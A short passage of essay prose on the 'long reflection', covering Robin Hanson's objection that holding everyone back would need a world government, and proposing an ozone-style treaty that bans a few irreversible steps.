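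For humanity, the reconciliation so far exists only in principle. Humanity's goal is open because nobody has been able to decide it, and no one is responsible for keeping it open. A government that expects to gain by settling distant planets first, or by building machines that share its own values, has little reason to wait for the rest of the world to finish deliberating. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would need something like a world government to hold everyone back, and that such a government might never give up that control. A treaty modeled on the ozone agreement would be less dangerous. It could forbid a short list of irreversible steps, with penalties that members would be willing to impose, and leave the question of humanity's goal to later generations.
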